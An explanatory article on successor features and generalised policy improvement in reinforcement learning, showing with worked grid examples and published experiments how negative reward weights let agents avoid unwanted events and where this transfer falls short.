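# Negative reward weights as a way to express avoidance in successor features and generalised policy improvement

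## What are successor features, and what does a negative weight mean in them?

Successor features are a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward. Most such agents learn a single task and must be retrained when the reward changes. An agent with successor features stores, for each behaviour it has learned, a forecast of how much of various things that behaviour will bring about, such as how many cups of coffee it will collect or how far it will travel. A new task is then a list of weights, one per thing, which the agent can act on without retraining. A designer expresses avoidance by giving an unwanted event a negative weight, which lowers a behaviour's expected reward in proportion to how much of that event the agent forecasts.

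### States, policies and action values

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process, a simplified model of a world in which an agent acts step by step. It has a set of states $S$ (every situation the agent can be in), a set of actions $A$, and *dynamics* $p(s'|s,a)$, which give the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Each step also yields a reward, a number that may be negative. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

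Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, use this same model. They count the first step's reward in full, multiply the second step's by $\gamma$, the third's by $\gamma^2$, and so on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward on the tenth step counts for about 0.39 of its full size.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *action value* of a policy is the total discounted reward to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

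$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s, a\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}$ stands for an average over the random outcomes that can occur while the agent follows $\pi$. An agent can use action values to improve on the policy they describe. If it has $Q^{\pi}$ for every state and action, it can take the action with the highest value in each state, and a theorem of Richard Bellman's guarantees that the resulting policy does at least as well as $\pi$. Computing $Q^{\pi}$ is called policy evaluation, and switching to the highest-valued action is called policy improvement. Much of reinforcement learning consists of alternating the two.

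$Q$ combines what an agent expects to find and how much each thing is worth into one number, and the two can't be separated afterwards. Suppose an agent has learned that turning left, which leads to coffee and some food on the way, is worth 0.7. If coffee becomes less valuable, 0.7 is wrong, and the agent can't tell from that number alone how far off it is.

### Separating the forecast from the preferences

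Successor features keep the ingredients apart. The construction begins with an assumption about reward, namely that it is a weighted sum:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w = \phi_1 w_1 + \phi_2 w_2 + \dots + \phi_d w_d$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of $d$ *features*, numbers recorded at each step. A typical feature is 1 on steps when the agent picks up food and 0 otherwise. The *weight vector* $w$ has one entry per feature and defines the task. For intuition, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, suggest reading features as salient events that may be "desirable or undesirable to the agent". Only $w$ changes from task to task, while the features and dynamics stay the same.

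The assumption is weaker than it looks. As the 2016 paper points out, any reward function at all fits the form, since a designer can make the reward itself one of the features. (Whether a given list of features covers the tasks that come up later is another matter, and a practical one.)

Now put the weighted sum into the definition of $Q$. The weights are fixed for the duration of a task, so they come out of the sum and out of the average:

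$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\phi_1 \cdot w + \gamma\, \phi_2 \cdot w + \gamma^2 \phi_3 \cdot w + \dots\right] = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\phi_1 + \gamma \phi_2 + \gamma^2 \phi_3 + \dots\right] \cdot w$$

(The subscripts on $\phi$ in this line number the steps, where above they numbered the features.) The bracket on the right no longer contains any preferences. It is a list of $d$ expected discounted sums, one per feature, and these are the *successor features* of the policy, written $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$. So

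$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$$

If $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy is certain to pick up exactly one item of food, on its third step, the food entry of $\psi$ is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If the pickup is only half likely, the entry is 0.405. If the policy picks up food on every step forever, the entry is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, the maximum at this discount. The entry is an expected count of pickups, with later ones discounted, rather than a probability.

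How does an agent come by these numbers? Successor features obey a recursion of the kind known as a Bellman equation:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \psi^{\pi}(s', \pi(s'))\right]$$

The count from this step onward equals the feature's value on this step plus $\gamma$ times the count from the next state onward. In the food example, the entry is 1 just before the pickup, $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ one step earlier, and $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ one step before that, which agrees with the direct calculation. Ordinary action values satisfy the same equation with reward in place of $\phi$, so any standard method for learning action values can also learn successor features by treating each feature as a reward.

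The recursion does not contain $w$. A policy is normally trained on a task with particular weights, but once it is fixed, its successor features describe only what happens when an agent follows it in this environment. A policy trained to fetch coffee also has an entry for food, and that entry is equally accurate whether the current task gives food a positive or a negative weight.

### Evaluating a known policy on a new task

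The first use of $\psi$ is to work out how well an existing policy would do at a task it was never meant for. The agent multiplies the stored successor features by the new task's weights and adds up the results, which is called *generalised policy evaluation* (GPE). *The Option Keyboard* (2021), a later paper in the same line of work, formally defines GPE as the evaluation of one policy under a set of reward signals. If the agent has the policy's value under each of $d$ basic signals, it can compute the policy's value under any of their infinitely many linear combinations as a weighted sum, which takes $d$ multiplications.

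DeepMind, the company where most of this research took place, published an illustration about commuting: Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, imagine an agent that travels from home to the office each day and stops for coffee on the way. The "blue" route has length 4 and passes café A, with three-star coffee and five-star food. The "yellow" route is longer and passes café B, where the coffee has five stars and the food three. On a day when the agent is late and has already eaten, distance matters 50% more than coffee and food does not matter at all. The weights are −1.5 for distance, 1 for coffee and 0 for food, and the blue route is worth

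$$(-1.5 \times 4) + (1 \times 3) + (0 \times 5) = -3$$

The next day the agent is hungry, and food matters as much as coffee. Nothing about the route has changed, so the agent only swaps the last weight:

$$(-1.5 \times 4) + (1 \times 3) + (1 \times 5) = 2$$

Values matter only in comparison with one another, so a value of −3 does not by itself mean the route is bad. On the first day, every route to the office might have a value below zero.

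In this example, an ordinary value-learning agent would store one number for each of the three roads out of home, and those numbers would be valid for only one set of preferences. A *model-based* agent would store a map of the whole neighbourhood and simulate routes, which works for any preferences but requires an accurate map and a lot of computation. The agent with successor features stores nine numbers for home, three for each road. That is much less information than a map, but enough to evaluate each known route under any weights.

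### Combining known policies

Evaluation alone would let the agent pick the best of its old policies and stick with it. *Generalised policy improvement*, or GPI, goes further. Let $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ be the *base policies*, the ones the agent learned beforehand. In each state $s$ the agent acts by the rule

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

The inner maximum is over base policies and the outer one is over actions. For each available action, the agent computes what the total would be if it took that action and then followed $\pi_1$ from then on, and does the same for $\pi_2$ and any other base policies. It keeps the highest total for each action, then takes the action with the highest of these. With two base policies and four actions, this requires eight short weighted sums. The agent repeats the calculation in each new state.

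GPI can do more than select one of the old policies because it repeats the calculation at every step. Each calculation assumes that the agent will follow one base policy from the next step on, but the agent can switch policies later. In the commute example, a third known route, the "orange" one, goes from home through a park to café A, on to café B and then to the office. With weights of −1.5 for distance and 1 each for coffee and food, the blue route has the highest value at home, so the agent sets off along it. When it recalculates at café A, the orange route through café B has a higher value than the blue route straight to the office, so it switches. The agent therefore goes from home directly to café A, then to café B and then to the office. This is the best route for those weights, and none of the three base policies follows it.

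GPI can recombine what the base policies do, and it never does worse than the best of them if the forecasts are exact, but it doesn't search the environment. In the same example, if the agent hadn't known the orange route, it would never have gone from A to B, because no base policy would have included a forecast of what lies that way.

In much of the reinforcement learning literature, "GPI" stands for generalised policy *iteration*, a broader and older idea than generalised policy *improvement*. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the abbreviation this way, for the general pattern in which evaluation and improvement build on each other while an agent learns one task. Generalised policy improvement is the single rule above, applied to a set of existing policies.

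### What the minus sign does

Consider the simplest task with something to avoid. There are two features, one that marks the goal (coffee collected) and one that marks the unwanted event (food collected). The weight vector is $w = (g, -\lambda)$, where the *goal weight* $g$ and the *penalty* $\lambda$ are both positive numbers. Write $\psi_{\text{goal}}$ for the expected discounted goal count under a policy, and $H$ for the *penalised count*, which is the expected discounted number of times the unwanted event occurs. Then $Q = \psi \cdot w$ becomes

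$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = g \, \psi_{\text{goal}}^{\pi}(s,a) - \lambda \, H^{\pi}(s,a)$$

In this framework, a negative weight means only that the agent's estimate of a course of action falls by $\lambda$ for each expected discounted occurrence of the penalised event. If a policy never triggers the event, $H$ is zero and the penalty doesn't lower its value, however large $\lambda$ is. Otherwise, each increase in $\lambda$ lowers the policy's value in proportion to $H$, so policies that trigger the event often lose the most.

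Suppose one base policy heads straight for some coffee, picks up food on the second step because it lies in the way, and reaches the coffee on the third. Another base policy goes round the food and reaches the same coffee on the fifth step. Neither collects anything afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct path has a goal count of 0.81 and a penalised count of 0.9, and the detour has a goal count of about 0.66 and a penalised count of zero. If $g = 1$, the detour is worth about 0.66 whatever the penalty. At a penalty of 0.1, the direct path is worth $0.81 - 0.09 = 0.72$, so the agent takes it. At a penalty of 1, the direct path is worth $0.81 - 0.9 = -0.09$, so the agent takes the detour. The weight on food is negative in both cases, but with the smaller penalty the agent still walks through the food.

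A negative weight is therefore better understood as a price than as a prohibition, and the original paper supports this reading. To motivate changing weights, Barreto and colleagues describe an agent that makes and sells several goods. The production line stays roughly the same while market prices move, and each new set of prices is a new $w$. Extending their example, a negative weight corresponds to something the firm has to pay to get rid of. In the commute example, each unit of distance subtracts 1.5 from the reward and each coffee star adds 1, so when food has no weight, café B's two extra stars justify at most $2/1.5$, or about 1.33, units of extra travel. If the yellow route is longer than about 5.33 units, the agent chooses the worse coffee.

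A negative weight penalises the expected number of events. A one-in-ten chance of picking up food on the next step adds 0.1 to $H$ and incurs a penalty of $0.1\lambda$, a tenth of the penalty for a certain pickup. The formula has no separate term for risk and no threshold beyond which an event becomes unacceptable. The penalty is also discounted, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ an event on the tenth step is penalised about 39% as much as one on the first. Both properties are harmless when the unwanted event is a slightly longer walk, but they deserve more attention when it is a collision.

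Changing a weight from 1 to −1 does not alter any base policy or any entry of $\psi$. The forecasts of how much food each policy will collect stay the same, but a high forecast now counts against an action. Avoidance can therefore emerge even from policies trained only to seek things out. For the same reason, designers usually record the event as a positive count and put the sign in the weight. The same count can then serve an agent that seeks food in the morning and avoids it in the afternoon. The 2016 paper compares $w$ to the tastes of an animal, for which food and water become more or less desirable as hunger and thirst come and go.

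Negative weights formally required no change to the framework, because the 2016 definition of the set of possible tasks includes every real vector $w$, and GPE and GPI apply to all of them in the same way.

### What "zero-shot" means here

Researchers often call this kind of transfer *zero-shot* because, if the environment's dynamics stay the same, the agent can take the weights for a new task and act on it without further learning. The hard part was learning the base policies and their successor features, which the agent did earlier. If the agent isn't given the weights, it has to infer them from samples of reward, but this is ordinary regression of rewards on features and much easier than learning to act.

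How strictly to define "zero-shot" is debated. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) rules out fine-tuning, explicit planning and "substantial computation" at test time. GPI avoids the first two. For the third, the paper proposes a strict standard called instant extraction, which requires that the computation needed to produce a new policy not grow with the number of stored behaviours. GPI fails this standard because its inner maximum runs over every base policy. The paper still places methods of this kind in a fuzzy region beyond the strict definition, since the search only selects among behaviours already represented. The distinction hardly matters for an agent with two base policies and four actions, but it would with many thousands of base policies.

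"Zero-shot" describes only how soon a policy is available. A zero-shot policy for "collect coffee, avoid food" may be close to optimal or far from it, depending on the agent's base policies.

### Where the framework came from

*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the *successor representation*, which stores a forecast of future states separately from reward, and illustrated it on a navigation task. For a fixed policy, the successor representation lists the expected discounted number of future visits to every state. Multiplying each entry by the reward in that state and adding the results gives the value of the policy. Successor features apply the same idea to events instead of states. The two are essentially the same when every possible transition has its own feature, but a handful of features is enough if only a handful of transitions ever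 carry reward.

The DeepMind article traces the separate idea of using value functions to combine behaviours back to at least the 1997 doctoral theses of Mark Humphrys and Jonas Karlsson. It describes a 2008 paper by Neville Mehta and co-workers as probably the first to use GPE and GPI together. In their setting, though, the agent chose one policy at the start and kept to it, so it would not have switched policies at café A.

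The present form of successor features dates from the 2016 paper, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2017. It extended Dayan's representation to features and continuous spaces, proved the GPI theorem, and tested successor features with GPI on a sequence of navigation tasks and a simulated two-jointed robotic arm. In the 2018 paper, Barreto and colleagues applied the method to a three-dimensional environment in which the agent sees only a first-person image. They also showed that features need not be designed by hand, because the rewards of a set of training tasks can serve as the features. Each entry of $\psi$ is then the ordinary action value of one policy on another policy's task. Finally, they extended the performance guarantees to tasks whose rewards are not exact weighted sums of the features.

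The journal paper *Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) appeared alongside the commuting article. It presented GPE and GPI as general operations for breaking a hard problem into many tasks. One experiment used a small grid world with two kinds of object, coffee and food, and an agent that had learned one policy for seeking each. One of the tasks put a negative weight on food.

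## How can policies that only learned to seek produce avoidance?

In the coffee-and-food experiment, Barreto and colleagues spread ten objects, each either coffee or food, over a 10-by-10 grid. The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right at a time. It gets a non-zero reward only when it picks up an object, and another object then appears in a random cell. When the task changed to "seek coffee, avoid food", the agent avoided food straight away, although its two base policies had only learned to seek.

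The same thing happened in the three-dimensional environment of the 2018 paper, where the agent saw only positive rewards while learning its base policies but still did well on test tasks with negative rewards. Barreto and colleagues took this as a sign that GPI combines the base policies "in a non-trivial way". Both how this combination works and how it can fail are easy to follow in a grid small enough to work through by hand.

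### One decision, number by number

Take a grid four columns wide and three rows high, and write each cell as (column, row), counting from zero at the bottom left.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | | | | |
| Row 1 | | | | |
| Row 0 | agent | | food | coffee |

The agent starts at (0,0), with food at (2,0) and coffee at (3,0). The episode ends when it reaches the coffee. Food does not come back once the agent picks it up, and a move into a wall takes one step but leaves the agent where it was. The discount is $\gamma = 0.9$ and the task is $w = (1, -1)$, which gives a reward of plus one for coffee and minus one for food.

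There are two base policies. The coffee-seeker takes a shortest path to the coffee and ignores food. Suppose it moves horizontally first when it has a choice, so from (0,1) it goes right along row 1 and then down. The food-seeker takes a shortest path to the food and then, with nothing left to seek, stays there by pushing against the bottom wall.

For each action, the agent looks up how much coffee and food each policy would collect if it took over after that action. Going right puts the agent at (1,0). From there the coffee-seeker walks over the food on step 2 and reaches the coffee on step 3, so its successor features are 0.81 for coffee and 0.90 for food. Going up puts the agent at (0,1). From there the coffee-seeker goes right three times, above the food, then down, and reaches the coffee on step 5 without collecting any food, so its successor features are $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$ for coffee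 and 0 for food.

The weights turn each pair of counts into a value:

| First action | Coffee-seeker: coffee, food | Value | Food-seeker: coffee, food | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.81, 0.90 | −0.09 | 0, 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Up | 0.656, 0 | 0.656 | 0, 0.729 | −0.729 |
| Left or down (wall) | 0.729, 0.81 | −0.081 | 0, 0.81 | −0.81 |

GPI keeps the higher of the two values in each row and then picks the row with the highest value, so the agent goes up. At (0,1) it repeats the calculation. Going right now has a value of $0.9^3 = 0.729$, going further up has a value of about 0.59, and going back down has a value of −0.081, because from (0,0) the coffee-seeker would walk through the food. The agent goes right at (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1), then goes down at (3,1) and reaches the coffee on step 5. No shorter route avoids the food, so this is the best possible behaviour for these weights.

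Both base policies would have gone right from the start, but GPI went up. *The Option Keyboard* notes that GPI can select an action that no base policy would choose, so no schedule for switching between the policies could reproduce the result. Blending the policies by mixing their probabilities for each action would not reproduce it either. *The Option Keyboard* objects that such a mixture no longer reflects what each skill was for, and the problem is easy to see in this grid, where any mixture of "right" and "right" is "right". The detour appears only because the agent compares the consequences of each action, and the consequences of going up include a walk along row 1 that the coffee-seeker would make for reasons unrelated to food.

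The food-seeker has the lower value in every row. GPI takes a maximum, not an average, so a policy that does very badly on the current task has no effect on the agent's choice. All of the avoidance comes from the coffee-seeker, not from running the food-seeking skill in reverse. The coffee-seeker's paths sometimes cross food, and its successor features record which ones do.

With the weights at (1, 1), the agent would go right based on the same stored numbers, for a value of 1.71. *The Option Keyboard* illustrates such a change of sign with a walking skill and a grasping skill. Adding the two reinforces both, while subtracting grasping from walking favours walking alone and may actively inhibit grasping. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) writes the GPI policy as a function of the state and the weight vector, and only the weights change in this example.

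### The same grid with a different habit

If the coffee-seeker instead moves vertically first where it has a choice, it steps down from (0,1) to (0,0) and then goes right along the bottom row.

It is exactly as good at seeking coffee as before. From (0,1), the coffee is four steps away by either route, and training on coffee alone gives no reason to prefer one. *The Option Keyboard* notes that a single reward can have several optimal policies whenever two actions tie for the highest value. Which one an agent learns may depend on something as trivial as the order in which a program lists the actions. From the starting cell, both versions follow the same path straight along row 0. They differ only in cells that the agent would not normally visit on its way to the coffee.

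Going right from (0,0) is still worth −0.09. But after going up, the coffee-seeker would now come straight back down and walk through the food on step 4, reaching the coffee on step 5. The value of going up is therefore

$$0.9^4 - 0.9^3 = 0.656 - 0.729 = -0.073$$

Every continuation that the agent knows of now crosses the food, whatever it does first. When the food comes on step $k$ and the coffee one step later, the value is

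$$-0.9^{k-1} + 0.9^{k} = -0.1 \times 0.9^{k-1}$$

This is always negative and rises towards zero as $k$ grows, so the best available action is the one that delays the food longest. The next table gives the values for the three cells of the left-hand column. It omits the food-seeker, whose values are again far lower.

| Agent's cell | Up | Right | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | **−0.073** | −0.090 | −0.081 (wall) | −0.081 (wall) |
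| (0,1) | **−0.066** | −0.081 | −0.073 (wall) | −0.081 |
| (0,2) | **−0.066** (wall) | −0.073 | **−0.066** (wall) | −0.073 |

From (0,0) the agent goes up twice, to (0,1) and then to (0,2), the top left corner. This is the cell from which the coffee-seeker would take longest to get to the food. The two best actions there are to push against the top wall and to push against the left wall, and both leave the agent where it is. Nothing has changed on the next step, so it makes the same choice and stays in the corner for good, without ever touching the food or getting any coffee.

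The agent goes wrong because its forecast doesn't match what it then does. At each step it picks its action assuming that the coffee-seeker will take over afterwards and walk through the food. But at the next step the agent recalculates instead of letting the coffee-seeker take over. Recalculating made GPI better than any single route in the commute example, because the agent could leave the blue route at café A, but in this grid it lets the agent postpone the same bad plan for ever.

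Discounting normally discourages delay, but it encourages delay when the best available total is negative, because a later loss is discounted more. The agent therefore gets trapped only if the penalty is large enough to make the whole trip look like a net loss (in this grid, above 0.9). With a smaller penalty and the same vertical-first policy, the agent would go straight through the food.

A stall of this kind wouldn't end on its own in the 10 by 10 grid, since new objects appear only when the agent picks something up. Stalls should be less common there, though, because the episode doesn't end with the first coffee. A coffee-seeker's forecast includes many later cups, and their combined value will often outweigh the food along the way. As long as some total stays positive, the agent does worse by waiting.

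### Why a return of zero is within the guarantee

An agent that stands in a corner for ever looks like a counterexample to the theorem behind GPI, but it isn't one. With exact forecasts, the guarantee that Barreto and colleagues proved is, for every state and first action:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \geq \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

At (0,0), the highest value of any base policy is −0.073. The agent in the corner collects nothing, so its return is exactly 0, which is higher. If its first move were forced right to (1,0), it would move away from the food and head for the same corner, again with a return of 0, whereas the coffee-seeker would get −0.09.

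*Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) adds to the theorem that a GPI policy that isn't optimal must be strictly better than the base policies somewhere. The stalled agent meets this condition too, and its improvement comes entirely from not picking up food. The best achievable return from the start is 0.656, but the theorem compares the GPI policy only with the base policies, so it guarantees little when they all do badly on the new task.

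### What gets the agent out of the corner

The direct repair is to add a base policy that learned on the mixed-sign task itself, with weights (1, −1). From (0,0) this policy goes round the food and reaches the coffee on step 5, so its successor features are 0.656 for coffee and 0 for food. Going up is now worth 0.656 instead of −0.073. Going right is worth 0.656 as well, because the new policy can still turn up at (1,0) and pass over the food from there. Whichever of the two the agent picks, it gets its coffee in five steps. (The horizontal-first coffee-seeker would have done equally well from this starting cell, and it never learned about penalties at all.)

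A policy that learned only to avoid food would not help. If the sole reward in training is −1 for food, standing still is already optimal, since it collects no food. Its successor features are zero for both coffee and food, so its value on the new task is 0. This is higher than −0.073, so GPI would adopt it at once. The agent would still get no coffee, and might not even climb to the corner first. Barreto and colleagues (2018) make this point more generally. They consider replacing the positive rewards in their training tasks with negative ones. Weighted sums of the new rewards cover exactly the same set of tasks as before, but standing still is now optimal for every training task, so GPI has no collecting behaviour to build on when a later task requires it. A task can therefore be written as a list of weights even if the base policies lack the behaviour it needs.

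The agent could also apply GPI repeatedly, each time computing the successor features of the GPI policy and adding that policy to its collection. The first round helps at some cells, but not at the starting cell. From (2,1), for instance, one step right leads to (3,1), where even the vertical-first coffee-seeker goes straight down to the coffee, so the GPI policy handles (2,1) correctly. Using this, the agent can handle (1,1) correctly in the second round, (0,1) in the third, and the starting cell in the fourth at the latest. As the 2016 paper points out, once the GPI policy has joined the collection, the older policies become redundant because it is at least as good as all of them, and the procedure becomes ordinary policy improvement. Each round also requires successor features for a newly created policy, so by then the agent is learning the new task, which transfer was supposed to make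 unnecessary.

Because of the grid's layout, an agent with the vertical-first coffee-seeker would have to make four moves from the starting cell (up, right, right, right) before that base policy could reach the coffee without touching food. GPI evaluates each move as if a base policy took over afterwards, so it finds a detour only if some base policy would complete it after a single move. In the horizontal-first grid, the coffee-seeker completed the detour after one step up.

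The limit also applies to tasks without any penalty. Thakoor and colleagues tested GPI on a simulated four-legged "ant" with four base policies, each for walking in a different direction. The ant was rewarded solely for reaching a target region. GPI succeeded only about half the time, because a single action followed by a walk in one fixed direction often misses the target. They then let the agent evaluate plans of the form "follow this policy, then switch to that one", with a fixed probability of switching at each step. The agent evaluates these plans by chaining together learned models of where each base policy leads, so the combinations need no extra learning. With one switch allowed, the ant reached nearly every target. It succeeded where plain GPI failed in 51% of test episodes. Both succeeded in a further 45%, but the version with the switch was faster, and both failed in 1%.

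The same idea works on the coffee grid. If the agent has four base policies that each always move in one direction, plain GPI fails again, because going up and then right for ever ends at the right-hand wall, one cell above the coffee, for a value of 0. Suppose one switch between policies is allowed, with a probability of one in nine per step, as in the ant experiment. Going up, then following "right" until the switch and "down" after it, is now worth about 0.19, so the agent sets off round the food. This value is well below 0.656 because the switch comes at a random moment, so some of the possible walks included in the value turn down too early, and a few of them land on the food. The agent doesn't make those mistakes because it recalculates at every step.

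These longer forecasts require models that predict which states the agent will visit. Such models are harder to learn than a few event counts, and Thakoor and colleagues name environments with high-dimensional states as an open difficulty. *Multi-Step Generalized Policy Improvement by Leveraging Approximate Models* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) likewise adds an approximate model of the environment to the library of policies, so that the agent can look several steps ahead. In the vertical-first grid, a look-ahead of two moves would still leave the agent in the top left corner. With three, it could plan to go right along the top row to (3,2), from where the coffee-seeker walks straight down to the coffee.

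## How well has it worked, and which base policies does it need?

In the hand-worked grid, avoidance depended on which way the coffee-seeking policy turned in a cell it would rarely visit. Base policies in published experiments acquire many such behaviours in training without anyone choosing them, and only experiments can show whether these produce useful avoidance. Results so far show that an agent with seek-only policies avoids things from its first step, but does clearly worse than an agent whose base policies were trained with a penalty.

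### A room full of objects

In the original paper on successor features, Barreto and colleagues tested avoidance by giving their agent a sequence of navigation tasks with some objects to pick up and others to avoid. The agent significantly outperformed the alternatives. But a sequence of tasks is a weak test of what seek-only policies can do. If an agent adds a policy to its library after every task, it may avoid things in a later task because it learned to avoid them in an earlier one.

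In 2018, Barreto and colleagues ruled this out by training on positive rewards alone. They built a room in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional simulator, with five each of televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agent saw only an 84 by 84 pixel image from its own position and had eight actions for moving or turning. It picked up any object it touched, and another of the same type then appeared at a random place. Each episode lasted one minute. A task is defined by four weights, one per object type, so the task 1, −1, 0, 0 means "collect the first type, avoid the second, ignore the rest". Each of the four base tasks gave a reward for one type.

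The nine test tasks used reward weights that were all positive, all negative, or mixed. The agent had to estimate these weights from the rewards it received. For comparison, Barreto and colleagues trained three agents on each test task with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values for a single task. The first kept the image-processing layers from the base tasks fixed and trained only the remaining layers, the second adjusted the image-processing layers too, and the third learned from scratch.

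The GPI agent had very good policies almost immediately, including on tasks with negative weights, where it sometimes did considerably better than the Q-learning agents. On some tasks the Q-learning agents eventually matched or overtook it.

A second version of the GPI agent better shows how well the avoidance worked. It started with the same four policies but also learned a new one for the task at hand, which GPI could use alongside them. On tasks with only positive weights, the new policy made virtually no difference. GPI picked it a few times early on, then went back to alternating among the old policies. On tasks with negative weights, GPI chose the new policy increasingly often, and the agent that had it eventually outperformed the agent that didn't. The four seek-only policies were therefore nearly sufficient for collecting objects, but left room for improvement when a task included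 objects to avoid.

### Two pairs of policies on one grid

The coffee-and-food experiment of 2020 had a similar outcome. Barreto and colleagues compared their GPI agent, which had two seek-only policies, with a Q-learning agent that learned the task "seek coffee, avoid food" from scratch, averaging the results over 100 runs. The GPI agent's reward stays constant because the agent learns nothing further. The Q-learning agent's reward starts far below that level, rises in an S-shaped curve and finishes above it. Barreto and colleagues call the GPI policy "reasonable" and suggest that an agent could use it as a starting point and refine it by learning.

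Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, asked whether other base policies would do better on the same kind of grid. Their agent had 50 steps to collect or avoid red and green items. They compared three libraries:

| Library | Training weights (red, green) | Tasks with one type wanted and the other penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Seek-only pair | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Poor |
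| One policy that seeks both | (0.71, 0.71) | Poor |
| Mixed-sign pair | (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | Good |

Alver and Precup tested 17 weight vectors, evenly spread over every combination of signs except both negative, which they considered uninteresting. They averaged the results for each task over 10 runs of 1,000 episodes. The mixed-sign pair did well on all 17 tasks, including those that rewarded both types, although neither of its policies had learned to collect both. Adding the other policies to this pair one at a time didn't change the results.

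The seek-only pair in the table is the same kind of library that looked good in 2020, and the two results are compatible because they use different comparisons. The striking comparison in 2020 was with an agent that had just started learning. If coffee and food are equally common, an agent that wanders at random picks up about as much of each and ends near zero, so a policy that favours coffee even moderately looks good beside it. Alver and Precup compared libraries with one another across the range of tasks, and the seek-only pair did worse than another pair of the same size. The 2020 chart also shows that the GPI agent, though reasonable from the start, is some way from the best attainable, because the trained Q-learning agent passes it at the right-hand end.

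The successor features explain much of the gap. The food entry in a coffee-seeking policy's successor features includes all the food that the policy would pick up later, and GPI counts this food against an action even though the agent will recalculate before it gets there. Suppose that after going left, the policy would collect 5 coffees and 3 items of food, and after going right, 4.5 coffees and 2 items of food (all discounted). With weights (1, −1), left is worth 2 and right is worth 2.5, so the agent goes right. A policy that had learned to avoid food might walk round all of it and collect 4.8 coffees after going left or 4.2 after going right. With that policy also in its library, the agent would go left.

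Alver and Precup looked at the learned successor features in a smaller version of the grid with two items of each type. For the state they examined, each policy in the mixed-sign pair had a forecast close to zero for the item it wasn't seeking, while the seek-only policies did not.

In another setting, the task changed every 500,000 steps, cycling through five weight vectors, and the agent had to infer the current weights from its rewards. The mixed-sign pair again transferred better than the seek-only pair. A deep Q-learning agent without a library did not adapt to the changes immediately and sometimes performed very badly on tasks it had already encountered.

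### Why so few policies can be enough

Alver and Precup also proved that, under certain conditions, a library with one policy per feature lets GPI earn the maximum total reward on every task that the features can express. This suggests that it was not just luck that two policies covered 17 tasks.

The conditions are strict. The environment must be deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Each feature must be either zero or a fixed positive number, and must be zero on the first step. The features must also be separately reachable, meaning that from any starting position, some path triggers every occurrence of one feature without triggering any of the others. On the grid, the agent must be able to collect all the red items without touching a green one.

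Each base policy must then trigger its own feature and no other. Alver and Precup call such a library a set of independent policies, and they train each policy on a task with a positive weight for one feature and negative weights for all the others. The exact sizes of these weights don't matter to the procedure. Four object types require four policies. But there are fifteen ways to divide those types into wanted and unwanted with at least one wanted, and infinitely many ways to weight them.

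The proof is short. If policy $\pi_i$ triggers only feature $i$, its successor features are zero everywhere except in entry $i$, and the weighted sum for its value collapses to one term. GPI then acts by

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \; w_i \, \psi_i^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

When $w_i$ is positive, following $\pi_i$ has a positive value while there is something left to collect. The agent pursues the wanted feature whose policy has the highest value, then the next. When $w_i$ is negative, following $\pi_i$ has a negative value, so the agent prefers any policy with a value of zero or more. It therefore collects everything with a positive weight and avoids everything with a negative one.

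The proof's collapsed formula leaves out food picked up by a move that the policy itself would never make, which matters for avoidance. A coffee policy that avoids food has a food entry of zero along its own path, but GPI also evaluates moves off that path, such as a step straight onto the food, for which the entry is 1. An agent that used the formula literally would not penalise that step. Real agents use the full successor features, which include the pickup, so the omission does not affect their behaviour.

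The theorem also defines success loosely, as total reward without discounting, so an agent that collects three coffees in ten steps counts as no better than one that takes forty steps. Alver and Precup accept this because guaranteeing true optimality would, in general, require a base policy for every possible weight vector, and there are infinitely many.

The assumption of separate reachability is a more important limit for penalties. If the agent can always collect all the coffee without collecting any food, it never has to trade one off against the other, so its best behaviour is the same whether the penalty on food is 0.01 or 100. In a grid where food blocks the only path to the coffee, the assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

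Deterministic dynamics are also a strong assumption, since a single slip can push an agent onto an item it was trying to pass. Alver and Precup tested the grid with slip probabilities of 0.125 and 0.25. The mixed-sign pair still did better than both alternatives on all the tasks, and adding more policies still didn't help. The results only compare libraries with each other, so they don't show how close any of them came to optimal behaviour on a slippery grid. They do suggest that forecasts near zero are useful even where forecasts of exactly zero are impossible.

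### Variety is not enough

Alver and Precup tested three existing methods for gathering base policies that are as different from one another as possible, an approach someone might take when the later tasks are unknown. None of the methods reliably produced a library that covered all the tasks.

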